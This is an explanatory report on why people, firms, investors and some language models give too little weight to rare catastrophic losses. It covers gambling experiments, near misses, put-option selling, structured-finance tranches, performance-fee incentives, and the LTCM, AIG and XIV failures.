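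The cause of the rest is unsettled. One possible cause is recency, which means giving the latest outcomes more influence than earlier ones. Wulff and colleagues found it only where people decided for themselves when to stop sampling, which suggests that people stop soon after seeing a result that convinces them. Another possible cause is that people underweight rare outcomes even when they have seen them, but estimates disagree. Twelve analyses found underweighting and 14 found overweighting. The clearest evidence for true underweighting is still Barron and Yechiam's experiment, because their students stated their beliefs as they chose.

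### When the rare loss is also the worst one

A 10% chance of a middling result is a poor model of a disaster. People remember the best and worst results of a series especially well, which could lead them to give a rare disaster more weight. Mason, Ludvig and colleagues (2023) tested how this tendency combines with the underweighting of rare outcomes in *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice*.

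In one experiment, 250 students at the University of Alberta clicked on pictures of doors to win or lose points that they could exchange for money. After every choice, they saw the results of both doors. In one group, the losing doors offered a sure loss of 4 points or a 10% chance of losing 40. Both doors lost 4 points on average, and 40 points was the worst loss in the experiment. In a second group, the rare outcome was zero, which was neither the best nor the worst result. For instance, students could win 36 points for sure or take a 90% chance of winning 40.

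The experiment had 288 such choices, and Mason and colleagues counted only the second half, after the students had had time to learn. If half of the choices involved losses, each student had by then seen the outcome of the losing gamble about 70 times, including about seven losses of 40 points. Nearly all of them must have known that the large loss was possible, but they still took the gamble 79% of the time.

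Mason and colleagues explain this with a simple model of memory. A person facing a choice recalls three past results of each door at random and picks the door with the better average. The chance that none of the three includes a 10% event is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 72.9%.

If none of the three memories is the 40-point loss, the gamble seems to lose nothing, which beats a sure loss of 4. If one of them is, the gamble seems to lose an average of 13.3 points, and the person takes the sure loss. The model therefore predicts that people will take the gamble 73% of the time. The same calculation gives a prediction for each of the four choices.

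| Sure option | Gamble | Rare outcome | Took the gamble | Three-memory model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lose 4 | 10% chance of losing 40, otherwise 0 | Worst result in the game | 79% | 73% |
| Win 4 | 10% chance of winning 40, otherwise 0 | Best result in the game | 24% | 27% |
| Win 36 | 10% chance of 0, otherwise win 40 | Neither best nor worst | 91% | 73% |
| Lose 36 | 10% chance of 0, otherwise lose 40 | Neither best nor worst | 7% | 27% |

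People underweighted rare outcomes less when those outcomes were also extreme. They chose as if they were ignoring an extreme rare outcome 76% to 79% of the time, compared with 91% to 93% for an unremarkable one. The three-memory model does not predict this difference because it treats all memories alike, so Mason and colleagues added a version in which extreme results are 5% more likely to come to mind. If that means five percentage points, the new version predicts that people will ignore extreme rare outcomes 61% of the time and unremarkable ones 86% of the time. It gets the direction of the difference right but predicts less neglect than the students showed.

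If a manager recalled three random days with the $100 tool, the chance that one of them included a failure would be about 1 in 3,300, even if the firm had decades of records. But people don't recall days at random, and a $2 million failure is more memorable than an ordinary day. Mason and colleagues make a similar point about swimmers who stay out of the sea for fear of sharks, even though they may know from experience that attacks are rare.

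### Whether the neglect is a mistake

Klingebiel and Zhu object that the usual comparison confuses how people learn the odds with how precisely they know them. Someone who reads "20%" knows the probability exactly, while someone who has seen one success in five tries does not, even though the frequency is the same.

Their example is a manager who can keep an old product that earns $2 million or launch a new one that earns $12 million if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. The manager has seen five other firms launch the new product and one succeed. The old product is the better choice if the true success rate is below 16.7%, so a manager who knows that the rate is exactly 20% should launch. But if the manager starts with no view about the rate, one success in five leaves a 26% chance that it is below 16.7%. The manager therefore has some reason to keep the old product, even though doing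 so looks like underweighting a rare success.

To separate the two effects, Klingebiel and Zhu compared three groups instead of the usual two. One group drew their own samples, a second read a record of someone else's draws, and a third read the same frequencies as exact probabilities. The researchers ran the experiment with 214 students and again with 299 online workers. About a third of the gap between the first and third groups came from the difference between a sample and an exact probability. The other two thirds came from drawing the sample oneself, although the data were too limited to rule out that this part was zero. Under the weighting formula, people who read exact probabilities treated a 10% chance as about 15%, those who read a record as 11%, and those who sampled as 6%.

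People who worked from samples, whether their own or someone else's, still chose the option with the higher expected payoff more often than people who had exact probabilities. Similarly, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) found in *Mind the (DH) Gap!* that the choices of 360 Americans came closer to expected value when they read a list of past payoffs than when they read the odds.

This is good evidence that underweighting can be sensible, but it leaves out the case that matters most for rare disasters. Klingebiel and Zhu reasonably dropped every choice in which the sampler had seen only one of the gamble's two outcomes, because the matching readers would have faced a choice between two certain outcomes. But nearly all firms have seen only one outcome after a year with the $100 tool, so the experiments that support the samplers' judgement don't cover them.

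### Warnings, clean runs and near misses

Real adopters usually have both a description and some experience, as when a firm reads the supplier's figures and then watches the tool work. When the two conflict, people tend to follow their experience. People who read that a gamble has a 1 in 20 chance of losing 20 points tend at first to choose a sure loss of 1 point instead, but they switch to the gamble after fewer than five rounds of seeing the results. There is a 77% chance that five rounds pass without the large loss, so most people will not have seen it by then.

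Warnings can still help. Klingebiel and Zhu note that experimenters who told samplers beforehand which outcomes were possible, without the odds, found little underweighting and sometimes overweighting. If this holds outside the laboratory, buyers may underweight rare failures more in complex systems than in simple ones. A supplier can list the ways a simple machine fails, and buyers who have read the list may keep the worst case in mind. Nobody can list all the failures of a complex system, so its buyers are more like samplers who were not told the possible outcomes. None of these experiments tested this by varying the complexity of a system.

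Hertwig and Wulff offer a case from outside the laboratory. North Korea carried out 147 missile tests between 1984 and March 2020, and visitors to Seoul have been surprised by how little attention people there pay to a launch. Hertwig and Wulff suggest that three decades of tests without an attack taught South Koreans to discount the threat. The same public reacted quickly and forcefully to COVID-19, which many observers attribute to a badly handled outbreak of another coronavirus, MERS, in 2015. A single case cannot prove the explanation, and South Koreans may be right that a test is not an attack. But experience plausibly made them respond less to missile tests, which had never led to disaster, and more to a new coronavirus after MERS.

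A record without disasters sometimes includes a warning in the form of a near miss, an event that could have been a disaster but was not, partly by luck. In one experiment in Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley's *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), people judged the manager of an unmanned space mission who had left a possible design flaw uninvestigated. Some read that the mission went well, some that the flaw ruined it, and some that the flaw appeared but luck saved the craft. People rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and well above the one whose mission failed.

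In another experiment, people decided whether to drive a Mars rover through threatening weather. All were given the same odds of damage, but those who learned that earlier rovers had come through similar weather unharmed were more willing to drive on. Dillon and Tinsley argue that near misses lower people's sense of danger without lowering the probability they would state, which is underweighting in its strict sense. A participant who doubted the stated odds could reasonably treat the earlier rovers' survival as evidence about the risk. That reasoning does not justify the ratings of the manager, because the readers knew that luck had saved the craft. Both scenarios resemble decisions that NASA engineers have had to make.

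### Small stakes, common "rare" events and people deciding alone

Researchers in this field usually call an event rare if its probability is 20% or less, a cutoff that Wulff and colleagues call practical but arbitrary. Most experiments use probabilities between 5% and 20%, far above the $100 tool's 0.01%. Under the small-sample account, neglect should get worse as events become rarer, since 20 draws miss a 10% event 12% of the time and a 1 in 10,000 event 99.8% of the time. But people who have never seen a disaster depend on what they have read or can imagine, and people tend to overweight small risks that are described to them. The experiments cannot show which effect is stronger at such low odds.

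The stakes in these experiments are also tiny. Wulff and colleagues found no sign that paying people according to their choices changed the gap, but the payments were small. In one experiment, a tenfold rise in the stakes made people draw 33 times instead of 11, and a gap of 13 points remained. Extra draws like these help with a 10% risk but hardly at all with a risk of 1 in 10,000. A 40-point loss is also a weak substitute for a wrecked plant or a death. Mason and colleagues' results suggest that people would give more weight to a more extreme loss, but researchers can't impose losses that severe to measure how much more.

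Finally, the people in these experiments decided alone and bore their own losses. A firm has engineers, insurers and lawyers who may have read about failures elsewhere, so it can draw on more experience than any one person. It may also have a manager whose bonus depends on this year's savings. The added experience should make a firm less likely to underweight rare failures, and the bonus should make it more likely, but the gambling experiments cannot measure either effect.

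### Whether language models show the same pattern

Firms increasingly let AI agents choose tools and suppliers, so some researchers have run these experiments on large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Horowitz and Plonsky (2025) used a gamble that works like the $100 tool in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*. It won 1 point 90% of the time and lost 10 points otherwise, an average loss of 0.1 points. The alternative always gave 0 points. Each player made 100 choices and saw the results of both options each time. People took the losing gamble 71% of the time. Two models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, took it between 74% and 90% of the time, depending on the model and on how it received the history of earlier results.

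The reasons differed between the models and people. The models avoided the gamble in the round after a large loss but had mostly returned to it one round later. They chose the option that had paid best in the last round 78% to 91% of the time, compared with 67% for people. Some models received the complete history in every prompt and could have worked out the average, but did not. People were least sensitive to a large loss three rounds after it happened, and then gradually became warier. Horowitz and Plonsky attribute this to a search for patterns in the results.

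Other work from the same period agrees in part. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) reports that, in a gambling task, every model tested treated unlikely events as even less likely than people did. But these were mostly small or early models, and later results vary with how developers trained the models. Ge and colleagues gave 20 models the same gambles either as stated odds or as a list of past payoffs. The leading models that reason before answering, such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, chose nearly the same way in both cases and stayed close to expected value. The leading conversational models changed their choices much more, as did many smaller reasoning models that anyone can download. This test was easier than Horowitz and Plonsky's because it used only three basic pairs of gambles and the models read past payoffs instead of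 experiencing them.

Agents that keep notes on their own work can turn one lucky or unlucky result into a rule. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested 11 current models on tasks with two interchangeable tools. A log of at least 180 past runs showed that one tool succeeded 80% to 93% of the time and the other 50% to 70%. Each model read an account of one more run, wrote a lesson from it, and passed the lesson to a fresh copy of itself, which could also see the log.

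When the better tool had failed by chance, the fresh copies chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time if given the lesson, compared with 0.4% if given an irrelevant note. When the worse tool had succeeded by luck, the lesson made almost no difference. Dillon and Tinsley found nearly the reverse in people, who were reassured by luck. Six of the models accounted for most of the effect, which was small or absent in the other five, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. The effect also shrank by about three quarters when the log included a statement that failures were independent of one another. But even the better tool failed at least 7% of the time, so the test covers only frequent failures. An agent using a tool that fails one day in 10,000 would rarely have any failure to write about.

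## Financial contracts with steady gains and rare large losses

The gambles in these experiments cost people a few cents, but investors take gambles with the same pattern of gains and losses using millions of dollars, and their results are on record. Someone who sells protection against a market crash is in much the same position as a firm with the $100 tool.

### Selling a put option, month by month

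A put option is a contract that insures its buyer against a price falling below a set level. Suppose a share index starts each month at 100. The seller charges $0.25 and promises to pay $1 for every point the index is below 90 at the end of the month. If the index ends at 90 or above, the seller keeps the fee and owes nothing, but if it ends at 60, the seller owes $30.

Now suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance each month of a fall to 60, and that the index otherwise stays above 90. The expected payout is

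1/100 × $30 = $0.30.

The seller collects $0.25 a month and loses $30 in a crash, so the contract breaks even if the chance of a crash is 1 in 120 each month. A seller who expects one crash every ten years will think the contract is fair. But crashes happen about once every eight years and four months, so the seller loses five cents a month on average.

If the chance of a crash is 1% each month, the chance of two years without one is 0.99^24, or about 79%. A seller with that record has collected $6 and paid nothing. By the rule of three, it would take about 30 years without a crash to show with 95% confidence that the risk is low enough for the seller to profit on average. Comparing records with other sellers on the same index doesn't help, because one crash hits them all in the same month.

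Two standard measures of risk also fail to show the danger. The Sharpe ratio is an investment's average return above that of a safe asset, divided by the standard deviation of its returns, which measures how much they vary. Over two years without a loss, the seller's return never varies, so the measured ratio is infinite, although the ratio calculated from the true odds is slightly negative. Value at Risk is usually the loss that an investor will exceed in only 5% of periods. The seller loses money in only 1% of months, so Value at Risk shows no loss, even when calculated from the exact odds.

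A clean record doesn't show that the contract is a bad one either. If the fee were $0.35, the seller would gain five cents a month on average and have the same history of unbroken gains. Sellers of real index puts have often had a positive expected return, since, according to research cited in *Option Strategies*, the trade has paid unusually well for its risk.

### A hypothetical fund with an enviable record

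Andrew Lo, a finance professor at MIT, calculated what this strategy would have earned at real market prices. *Risk Management for Hedge Funds* (Lo, 2001) compares the record of an invented fund, Capital Decimation Partners, from January 1992 to December 1999 with that of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies.

| | Capital Decimation Partners | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Average monthly return | 3.7% | 1.4% |
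| Standard deviation of monthly returns | 5.8% | 3.6% |
| Sharpe ratio, annual | 1.94 | 0.98 |
| Losing months, out of 96 | 6 | 36 |
| Worst month | −18.3% | −8.9% |
| Final value of $10 million | $272 million | $37 million |

Running the fund takes no skill. Each month it sells put options on the S&P 500 that pay out if the index falls more than about 7% and expire within three months. It sells as many as its capital allows under the exchange's deposit rules. Its worst months were August and September 1998, when it lost 18.3% and 16.2%. It gained 27.0% and 22.8% in the next two months and finished the year up 87.3%.

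No crash in the eight years was large enough to destroy the fund, but Lo's log of its first trades shows how exposed it was. In December 1991 the fund had $10 million and sold 2,300 puts that would pay out if the S&P 500, then at 387, fell below 360. Each put covered 100 times the index. A fall of about 19% by the time the puts expired in March would have cost the fund all its money, and a fall of 30% would have cost nearly twice that. The index had fallen about 20% in a single day in October 1987.

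Lo calls the trick well known and says that most sophisticated investors can avoid it in its plain form, but it is much harder to spot in disguise. A second invented fund sells no options. Instead, it trades shares to copy the payoff of having sold a put, buying more as a price falls and selling as it rises. In one stock, its holding rises from 5,850 shares to 33,013 in the week the price drops from $40.25 to $36.50. An investor who saw every trade in 500 such stocks would probably think the manager was hunting for bargains. Lo concludes that even full disclosure of a fund's positions does not reveal its risk.

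Failed funds also tend to disappear from view, because few databases of hedge funds (lightly regulated funds for wealthy investors and institutions) keep the histories of those that have closed. Picking a winner from a list is misleading even without hidden risks. Lo calculates that the best of 30 managers with no skill will still show a Sharpe ratio of about 2.04 on average, which is higher than that of Capital Decimation Partners.

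Insuring other people against disasters can still be reasonable. Lo notes that catastrophe reinsurers, which insure insurance companies against events such as hurricanes, make a business of taking on the same type of risk. They accept rare losses knowingly, because they study the size and probability of each kind of loss and set aside capital to pay for it.

### Pooled loans and "safe" slices

Banks found another way to sell exposure to rare disasters, and many of the buyers thought they were buying safe assets. A bank pools loans and sells claims, called tranches, on the repayments. Holders of the junior tranche absorb the first losses, and holders of the senior tranche lose money only when the junior tranche is used up.

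Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2009), in *The Economics of Structured Finance*, explain the method with two loans. Each pays $1, or nothing if the borrower defaults, which happens 10% of the time. The junior claim pays only if both borrowers repay. The senior claim loses only if both default. If the defaults are independent, the chance of that is

10% × 10% = 1%.

A senior claim on two risky loans, which fails only if both borrowers default, is fairly safe when the defaults are independent. But if the borrowers always default together, the claim fails 10% of the time, as often as either loan. At a correlation of 0.2, it fails 2.8% of the time, nearly three times as often as it would if the defaults were independent. The same arithmetic applies to two safeguards with a common cause of failure.

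Banks could repeat the process. The junior claim in the example fails 19% of the time, which few cautious investors would accept. If a bank pools it with a junior claim from another pair of loans and divides the result again, the new senior claim fails only 3.6% of the time, provided the four loans default independently. The calculation relies more heavily on that assumption with each round.

Coval and colleagues simulated 40 pools of 100 bonds each. Every bond had a 5% chance of defaulting within five years, and half its value was recoverable. They set the default correlation at 0.2 within a pool and at zero between pools. The senior 88% of each pool earned the top credit rating, AAA. They then combined the middle tranches of the 40 pools and divided them again, and the middle slice of this second round also earned AAA. When they raised the bonds' default rate from 5% to 10%, the first-round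 senior tranche lost only about 0.01% of its expected payoff. The second-round AAA slice lost half of its expected payoff and fell below the lowest rating.

By the middle of 2007, 37,000 structured products had the top rating, AAA, in the United States alone. About 60% of structured products worldwide were rated AAA, compared with less than 1% of corporate bonds. That year the rating agency Moody's downgraded 14% of the AAA tranches it had rated in pools of asset-backed securities, a large category of these products. Sales of structured products fell from about $100 billion a quarter at their peak to less than $5 billion a quarter in early 2008.

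Investors had little chance of learning the correlation from past data. Lending to borrowers with poor credit records had grown from $97 billion in 1996 to about $600 billion in 2006, so most of the loans had never been through a slump. Even a longer history might not have revealed it. In Lo's example, two investments have nothing in common except a catastrophe that strikes both in one period out of 1,000. If the catastrophe's effect on returns has ten times the variance of their ordinary returns, their measured correlation is below 0.01 over the whole record but about 0.91 during the catastrophe.

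Buying the senior tranche of a large loan pool closely resembles selling puts. The bad luck of individual borrowers averages out across the pool, so only a slump across the whole economy can cause losses in the senior tranche. Coval and colleagues therefore describe its buyers as selling insurance against a severe downturn. They also argue that these buyers earned much less than they could have by selling such insurance directly in the options market. That is hard to explain if the buyers understood the risk.

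### When nobody thinks of the worst outcome

An investor can misjudge the probability of a slump or never consider one at all. *Neglected Risks, Financial Innovation, and Financial Fragility* (Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny, 2012) models a market in which people don't consider the worst outcome. The model is probably the closest formal account of people adopting too much of an innovation because they neglect a rare loss.

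In the model, investors badly want safe savings and cannot find enough government bonds. They judge any security by the worst payoff they can think of. A bank owns a pool of loans whose payoff depends on the economy. The figures below are illustrative.

| State of the economy | Probability | The pool pays |
|---|---|---|
| Growth | 91% | $120 |
| Downturn | 5% | $90 |
| Recession | 4% | $60 |

The bank sells claims that each promise $1 whatever happens. If everyone considers all three states, it can sell only 60 claims, because a recession would leave it with $60. Gennaioli and colleagues assume instead that people consider only the two most likely states. People then treat a downturn as the worst case, and the bank sells 90 claims. In the paper's notation, the number sold is *y*_d/*R* instead of *y*_r/*R*, where *y*_d and *y*_r are the pool's payoffs in a downturn and a recession and *R*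 is the sum promised on each claim. The excess depends on the gap between the worst outcome people consider and the worst that can happen. Here the bank sells 30 extra claims, 50% more than the pool can support.

Then some mildly bad news arrives, perhaps the failure of a bank. Suppose such news has a 75% chance of appearing before a recession, 55% before a downturn and 50% before growth. The probability of a recession rises only from 4% to 5.9%, but it is now slightly higher than that of a downturn, at 5.4%. Investors therefore think of the recession instead of the downturn, and realize that in a recession each claim would pay 67 cents. The average repayment is still about 98 cents, but investors who care only about the worst case now value the claim a third lower, and they all try to sell. The price can fall by as much as a third, unless the bank that sold the claims has kept enough cash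 to buy them back.

Nobody in this example has borrowed money, so the crash does not depend on forced sales by indebted investors. The harm comes from the 30 extra claims, not from the innovation itself. When everyone foresees the recession, the bank sells only 60 claims, earns a profit, and leaves investors no worse off. In a second version of the model, the bank has to invest in new projects to back its claims, and it may fund projects that would not be worthwhile otherwise. Gennaioli and colleagues suggest that American housebuilding before 2007 was an example. In this version, both the bank and its investors can lose.

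The main result also holds if the bank understands the risk and only the investors neglect it. The bank may still profit from putting all its money into making claims and keeping none back for a crash. Two of the four explanations can then apply to the same contract, because its buyers underestimate the loss and its seller knows that the buyers will bear it.

Gennaioli and colleagues see the same sequence of events in three American markets. In the 1980s, banks built mortgage securities to withstand any wave of early repayments seen in the past, but homeowners repaid at record rates when interest rates fell sharply in the early 1990s. Money market funds promised never to fall below $1 a share, but the bankruptcy of the investment bank Lehman Brothers in 2008 pushed one fund below that price. Investors in the top-rated (AAA) mortgage securities of the 2000s knew that house prices could fall,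 but the speed of the fall and its effect on these securities surprised them.

Other economists think that banks bought risky securities because they counted on a government rescue. Gennaioli and colleagues reply that before the summer of 2007 insurance against a bank's default was very cheap, and that banks lent freely to hedge funds with mortgage securities as collateral. The low price of insurance proves little, since default insurance would also be cheap if everyone expected a rescue. Their stronger evidence is that few Wall Street professionals forecast such a rapid fall in house prices, and that the rating models largely failed to account for how sensitive the AAA securities were to it. This evidence also counts against the view that the crisis was bad luck and that its risk had been priced correctly.

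The model assumes that people neglect the least likely state, so it is not by itself evidence that they do. It also assumes that investors are extremely risk-averse, though Gennaioli and colleagues report similar results with milder risk aversion.

### Pay that rewards the gamble

A manager can sell disaster insurance too cheaply without making a mistake if other people pay for the disaster. If the put seller who collects $0.25 a month and owes $30 after a crash is a company with only $10, it hands over the $10 after a crash and closes. Its expected cost is then $0.10 a month instead of $0.30, so it has an expected gain of $0.15 a month on a contract that would lose money for a richer seller. This happens because of limited liability, the rule that a company's owners can lose no more than they put in.

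A buyer who expects this should refuse to pay $0.25 for a promise worth $0.10. But if the buyer expects the government to rescue the company and pay the other $20, the promise is worth $0.30 again. The buyer and seller have then both judged the odds correctly, and on average the buyer gains 5 cents a month and the seller gains 15 cents, while taxpayers lose 20 cents.

Performance fees have a similar effect in investment funds. Under the common "two and twenty" arrangement, a hedge fund manager takes 2% of the fund each year plus 20% of any return above a benchmark. The manager shares the gains but does not pay for the losses. *The Hedge Fund Game* (Foster and Young, 2007) calculates how much a manager with no skill could earn this way.

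In their scheme, the manager wants to beat a safe investment by 10% a year. Early in the year, the manager sells options that will wipe out the fund if some unlikely market event occurs, and invests the proceeds along with the rest of the money. With $100 in the fund, the options bring in $10, and if the event occurs, the fund owes all $110. At fair prices the chance of the event is at most 1 in 11. Otherwise the fund ends up with $110 and looks like the work of a gifted investor. The chance of doing this ten years in a row is at least

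(1/1.1)^10 ≈ 38.6%.

Foster and Young apply this to a fund that starts with $100 million when safe bonds pay 5%. A manager who could beat bonds by 10% every year would earn more than $80 million in fees over ten years. The manager with no skill expects to earn more than $40 million. The unskilled manager's investors have a 61% chance of losing everything. On average, they end the decade with about $104 million, compared with $163 million from bonds.

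Foster and Young then test four reforms and find that none of them keeps unskilled managers out.

- A high-water mark pays the bonus only when the fund passes its previous peak. This doesn't trouble the unskilled manager, whose fund rises every year until it vanishes.
- Delaying the bonus for ten years leaves an expected final payment of $43.3 million. The fund probably won't survive, but if it does it has grown to $352 million.
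- Managers who must invest their own money in the fund lose nothing on average by gambling with it, because the options are fairly priced. They still expect to collect fees from everyone else.
- Managers could pay a penalty for failure from money set aside in advance. But a penalty large enough to deter the unskilled also deters the skilled, who could earn more by investing the set-aside money for themselves.

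These results assume a manager who cares only about average earnings, not reputation, so they show how much room there is for abuse but not how common it is. Foster and Young cite research showing that many hedge funds have returns like those of a put seller, but they add that this doesn't prove the managers intend it. It makes little difference to the fund's investors whether a manager is a fraud or a lucky gambler who believes in his own talent.

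The published version of the paper, *Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers*, concludes that no pay scheme based on past returns alone can separate skilled managers from unskilled ones. Managers would also have to reveal their positions and strategies. Lo's second fund shows why positions alone might not be enough.

The same reasoning applies to a manager who adopts the $100 tool, collects a bonus on each year's savings and moves to another firm before the tool fails. To prevent this, firms would have to look at how the savings arise.

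### Three failures

Long-Term Capital Management was a hedge fund whose partners included two Nobel laureates in economics, Robert Merton and Myron Scholes. It mostly bet that small price differences between similar bonds would shrink, and it returned more than 40% after fees in both 1995 and 1996. At the start of 1998 it had about $4.7 billion in capital and some $125 billion in debt, so a fall of less than 4% in the value of its assets would wipe out its capital. Russia defaulted on its government debt that August, and investors everywhere rushed to the safest assets. Lo says that many correlations changed overnight from 0 to 1. The fund lost about $4.6 billion in less than four months. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York arranged for 14 financial firms to put in $3.6 billion to prevent a disorderly collapse.

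Underestimation fits this case best. The partners had little reason to knowingly risk ruin, because much of their own wealth was in the fund, and they lost most of it. They even returned $2.7 billion to outside investors at the end of 1997 without shrinking their bets to match, which left less capital to absorb a loss.

AIG, then one of the world's largest insurers, sold credit default swaps, which pay the buyer if a loan or bond defaults. By the end of 2007 it had insured more than $500 billion of debt this way, including about $78 billion of securities backed largely by mortgages. In August 2007 Joseph Cassano, who ran the unit that sold the swaps, told investors that he could hardly imagine losing a dollar on them. But AIG had agreed to hand over cash as security if the insured debt lost value or its own credit rating fell. In September 2008 it could not meet the demands for cash and took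 an $85 billion loan from the Federal Reserve. The government committed about $182 billion in total, though it eventually recovered more than it had paid in.

If Cassano meant what he said, he had underestimated the loss, and so had the rating agencies. But the losses also fell largely on others. The unit's staff shared in its profits during the good years, and the rescue paid AIG's trading partners in full, so neither group had much reason to ask whether AIG could pay. The public record doesn't show how much the underestimate and the incentives each contributed.

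The third failure was the collapse of XIV, which took a single afternoon. XIV was a security issued by the bank Credit Suisse that let ordinary investors bet on calm markets. It rose when futures on the VIX, an index of how much traders expect the S&P 500 to swing over the next month, went down. It nearly tripled in value during 2017. On 5 February 2018, the S&P 500 fell about 4%, and XIV, which had held $1.9 billion the Friday before, lost 96.3% of its net asset value, falling from $115.55 at the previous close to $4.22, according to *Inverse VIX ETN Shuts Down* (2018).

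The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution that serves central banks, traces the collapse to the products themselves in *The equity market turbulence of 5 February* (2018). Issuers had to readjust their positions at the end of every day. Suppose a product like XIV has $100 in assets and has bet $100 that VIX futures will fall. If the futures rise 10%, it has $90 left but a bet worth $110, so it must buy $20 of futures to match its bet to its assets. A product that makes a double bet on rising futures starts with $100 in assets and $200 of futures. After the same rise it has $120 and $220 but needs $240 of futures, so it must also buy $20. Both kinds of product therefore had to buy at the same time. Other traders knew this and bid up the price in advance, and each rise forced more buying. At 16:08 about a quarter of the market changed hands within one minute.

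BIS gives XIV's loss as 84%, probably because it used the market price instead of the value of the underlying assets. It puts the four main products of this type at only about $4 billion in assets at the end of 2017, but they were large enough to cause the event that destroyed XIV. XIV became more dangerous as more people adopted it, unlike the put example, where sellers face a fixed 1 in 100 risk of a crash.

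Losses falling on others cannot explain why people bought XIV, because its buyers lost their own money. Many may have misunderstood it. *Complex short Vix products draw fire as vol plumbs lows*, published before the crash, reports that analysts worried retail investors did not understand how the products worked. According to BIS, issuers marketed the products for short-term use, but many people held them as long-term bets on low volatility.

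Some buyers may also have underweighted the risk of a large loss. The product's documents described the danger, but its price had mostly gone up, and people in experiments tend to follow experience when it conflicts with a description. Others may have accepted the risk knowingly, since they could not lose more than they invested. Telling these explanations apart would require evidence of what buyers believed in January 2018.

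Credit Suisse, the issuer, escaped losses because it had made trading firms supply hedges, or offsetting positions, in exchange for new units, according to *XIV hedging rule helped protect Credit Suisse*. Reuters' *Credit Suisse Must Face Lawsuit over U.S. ‘Volatility’ Crash* (2021) reports that investors later sued, claiming they had lost $1.8 billion while the bank made at least $475 million. They accuse the bank of deliberately collapsing the market with its own trading that afternoon. The case was still running in March 2026, when a federal judge refused them an early appeal, according to *VIX Note Investors Denied Appeal Bid In Credit Suisse Suit* (Ruscoe, 2026).

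### Where the comparison with technology breaks down

A contract's worst loss is usually written into its terms. The put seller can calculate in advance that they can lose at most $90, because the index cannot fall below zero. The buyer of a tranche can lose its full price. XIV's January 2018 pricing supplement, quoted by the consultancy SLCG, warned that if the underlying futures rose by more than 80% in a day, XIV would very probably lose at least 80% of its value and Credit Suisse could then close it. This happened a week later. A firm that adopts a new control system or AI agent has no such document, and its engineers may never have thought of the failure that ruins the firm.

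The seller of a call option, which obliges the seller to deliver shares at a fixed price, can lose any amount because a share price has no ceiling. People can also overlook written contract terms. Several of AIG's senior executives told federal investigators that they had not known their contracts required cash security until the demands began in July 2007.

The terms also give the size of a loss but not its probability. A put seller who knows that the most they can lose is $90 still can't tell a 1 in 100 risk from a 1 in 120 risk, and that difference decides whether the contract is worth selling. Knowing the limit is still useful, because the seller can hold enough capital to survive the loss or pay someone else to take the extreme part of the risk. A seller who covers falls below 90 can buy a put that covers falls below 80. A crash to 60 then costs $10 instead of $30, plus the price of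 the second put. The owner of the $100 tool may find an insurer willing to cover extreme losses, but the insurer would first need some idea of how bad a failure could be.

Contracts and technologies also differ in what a disaster destroys. The $30 that the put seller loses goes to the buyer, so the payment itself doesn't reduce total wealth as a wrecked plant does. A large enough financial failure can still spread through the economy, as in 2008. The buyer of a put also wants to know how likely a crash is and will bargain over the fee, whereas people who live near the plant may have no chance to negotiate compensation for their risk.

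## Option prices and insurance: what people pay to avoid rare losses

The price of a put option shows how seriously the market takes the chance of a crash.

The put in the earlier example paid $30 in a crash, cost $0.25 a month and broke even at one crash in 120 months. If buyers paid $0.45 instead, they would break even at one crash in 67 months, or 1.5% of months. Crashes come in 1% of months in the example, so these buyers would on average get back only two thirds of what they spent. Protection against a crash in the American stock market has usually been expensive, whereas it should be too cheap if investors underweight rare losses.

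### What crash protection has cost

Bondarenko (2014), in *Why Are Put Options So Expensive?*, calculated what buyers of one-month puts on the S&P 500 earned between 1987 and 2000. On average, puts that paid out after any fall in the index lost 39% of their price each month, and puts that paid out only after a fall of more than 6% lost 95%.

Carr and Wu (2009) looked at the same question in *Variance Risk Premiums*. The variance of an index is roughly the average of its squared daily movements, so it jumps in a crash. The variance risk premium is the gap between the variance investors pay for in advance, which option prices imply, and the variance that follows. Suppose options imply a volatility (the square root of variance) of 20% and the index then has a volatility of 16%. The buyer has paid for 20² = 400 units of variance and received 16² = 256, a loss of 36%. In a crash month with a volatility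 of 80%, the buyer would receive 6,400 units, so about one such month in 43 would be enough to break even.

Carr and Wu studied options on five stock indexes and 35 companies from 1996 to 2003. For the large American indexes, the later variance was on average well below the level implied by option prices. The gap differed widely between individual companies, so buyers seem to pay a high price mainly for protection against turmoil across the whole market.

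### Three readings of an expensive put

Suppose the put costs $0.45 and the record shows a crash in 1% of months. There are at least three explanations.

A 1% chance of receiving $30 in a crash is worth $0.30 on average. One explanation for why people pay $0.45 for it is that this is a fair price for the risk. In a crash, the buyer's other investments have fallen and the buyer's job may be in danger, so an extra dollar is worth more than usual. If the buyer values a dollar in a crash at $1.50, $0.45 is the right price. This explains why protection against a market-wide crash costs more than protection against trouble at one company. But Carr and Wu found that standard models of the reward for risk account for only a small part of the premium, and Bondarenko found that no model in a fairly broad class could explain the put prices.

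The second is that buyers overestimate the chance of a crash, or know that it is 1% but choose as if it were 1.5%. Prospect theory predicts the latter for people who are told the odds.

The third explanation is that crashes do happen in 1.5% of months, but the record contains too few of them. If crashes happened in 1% of months, there would be a 21% chance of 13 years without one, and someone who bought puts throughout those years would have lost everything spent on them, even at a fair price. *Understanding Index Option Returns* (Broadie, Chernov and Johannes, 2009) showed that, for this reason, the heavy losses on puts far below the market are not statistically unusual. A simple standard model with no mispricing often produces losses as large in a sample of that length.

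The missing-crash reading works less well for puts that pay out after any fall. If the index stands at 100 and such a put costs $2, a 39% loss is $0.78 a month, or about $9.40 a year. Making up for that would take an extra one-month fall of 20% about every two years, and such falls have been far rarer. Broadie and colleagues also found that option returns remain puzzling after removing the effect of ordinary market movements. They explained this by extra compensation for the risk of sudden jumps and by investors' uncertainty about the true odds. Fair compensation for risk and a sample with unusually few crashes therefore explain much of the evidence, and overweighting may explain some of the rest. None of these three readings implies that investors give crashes too little weight.

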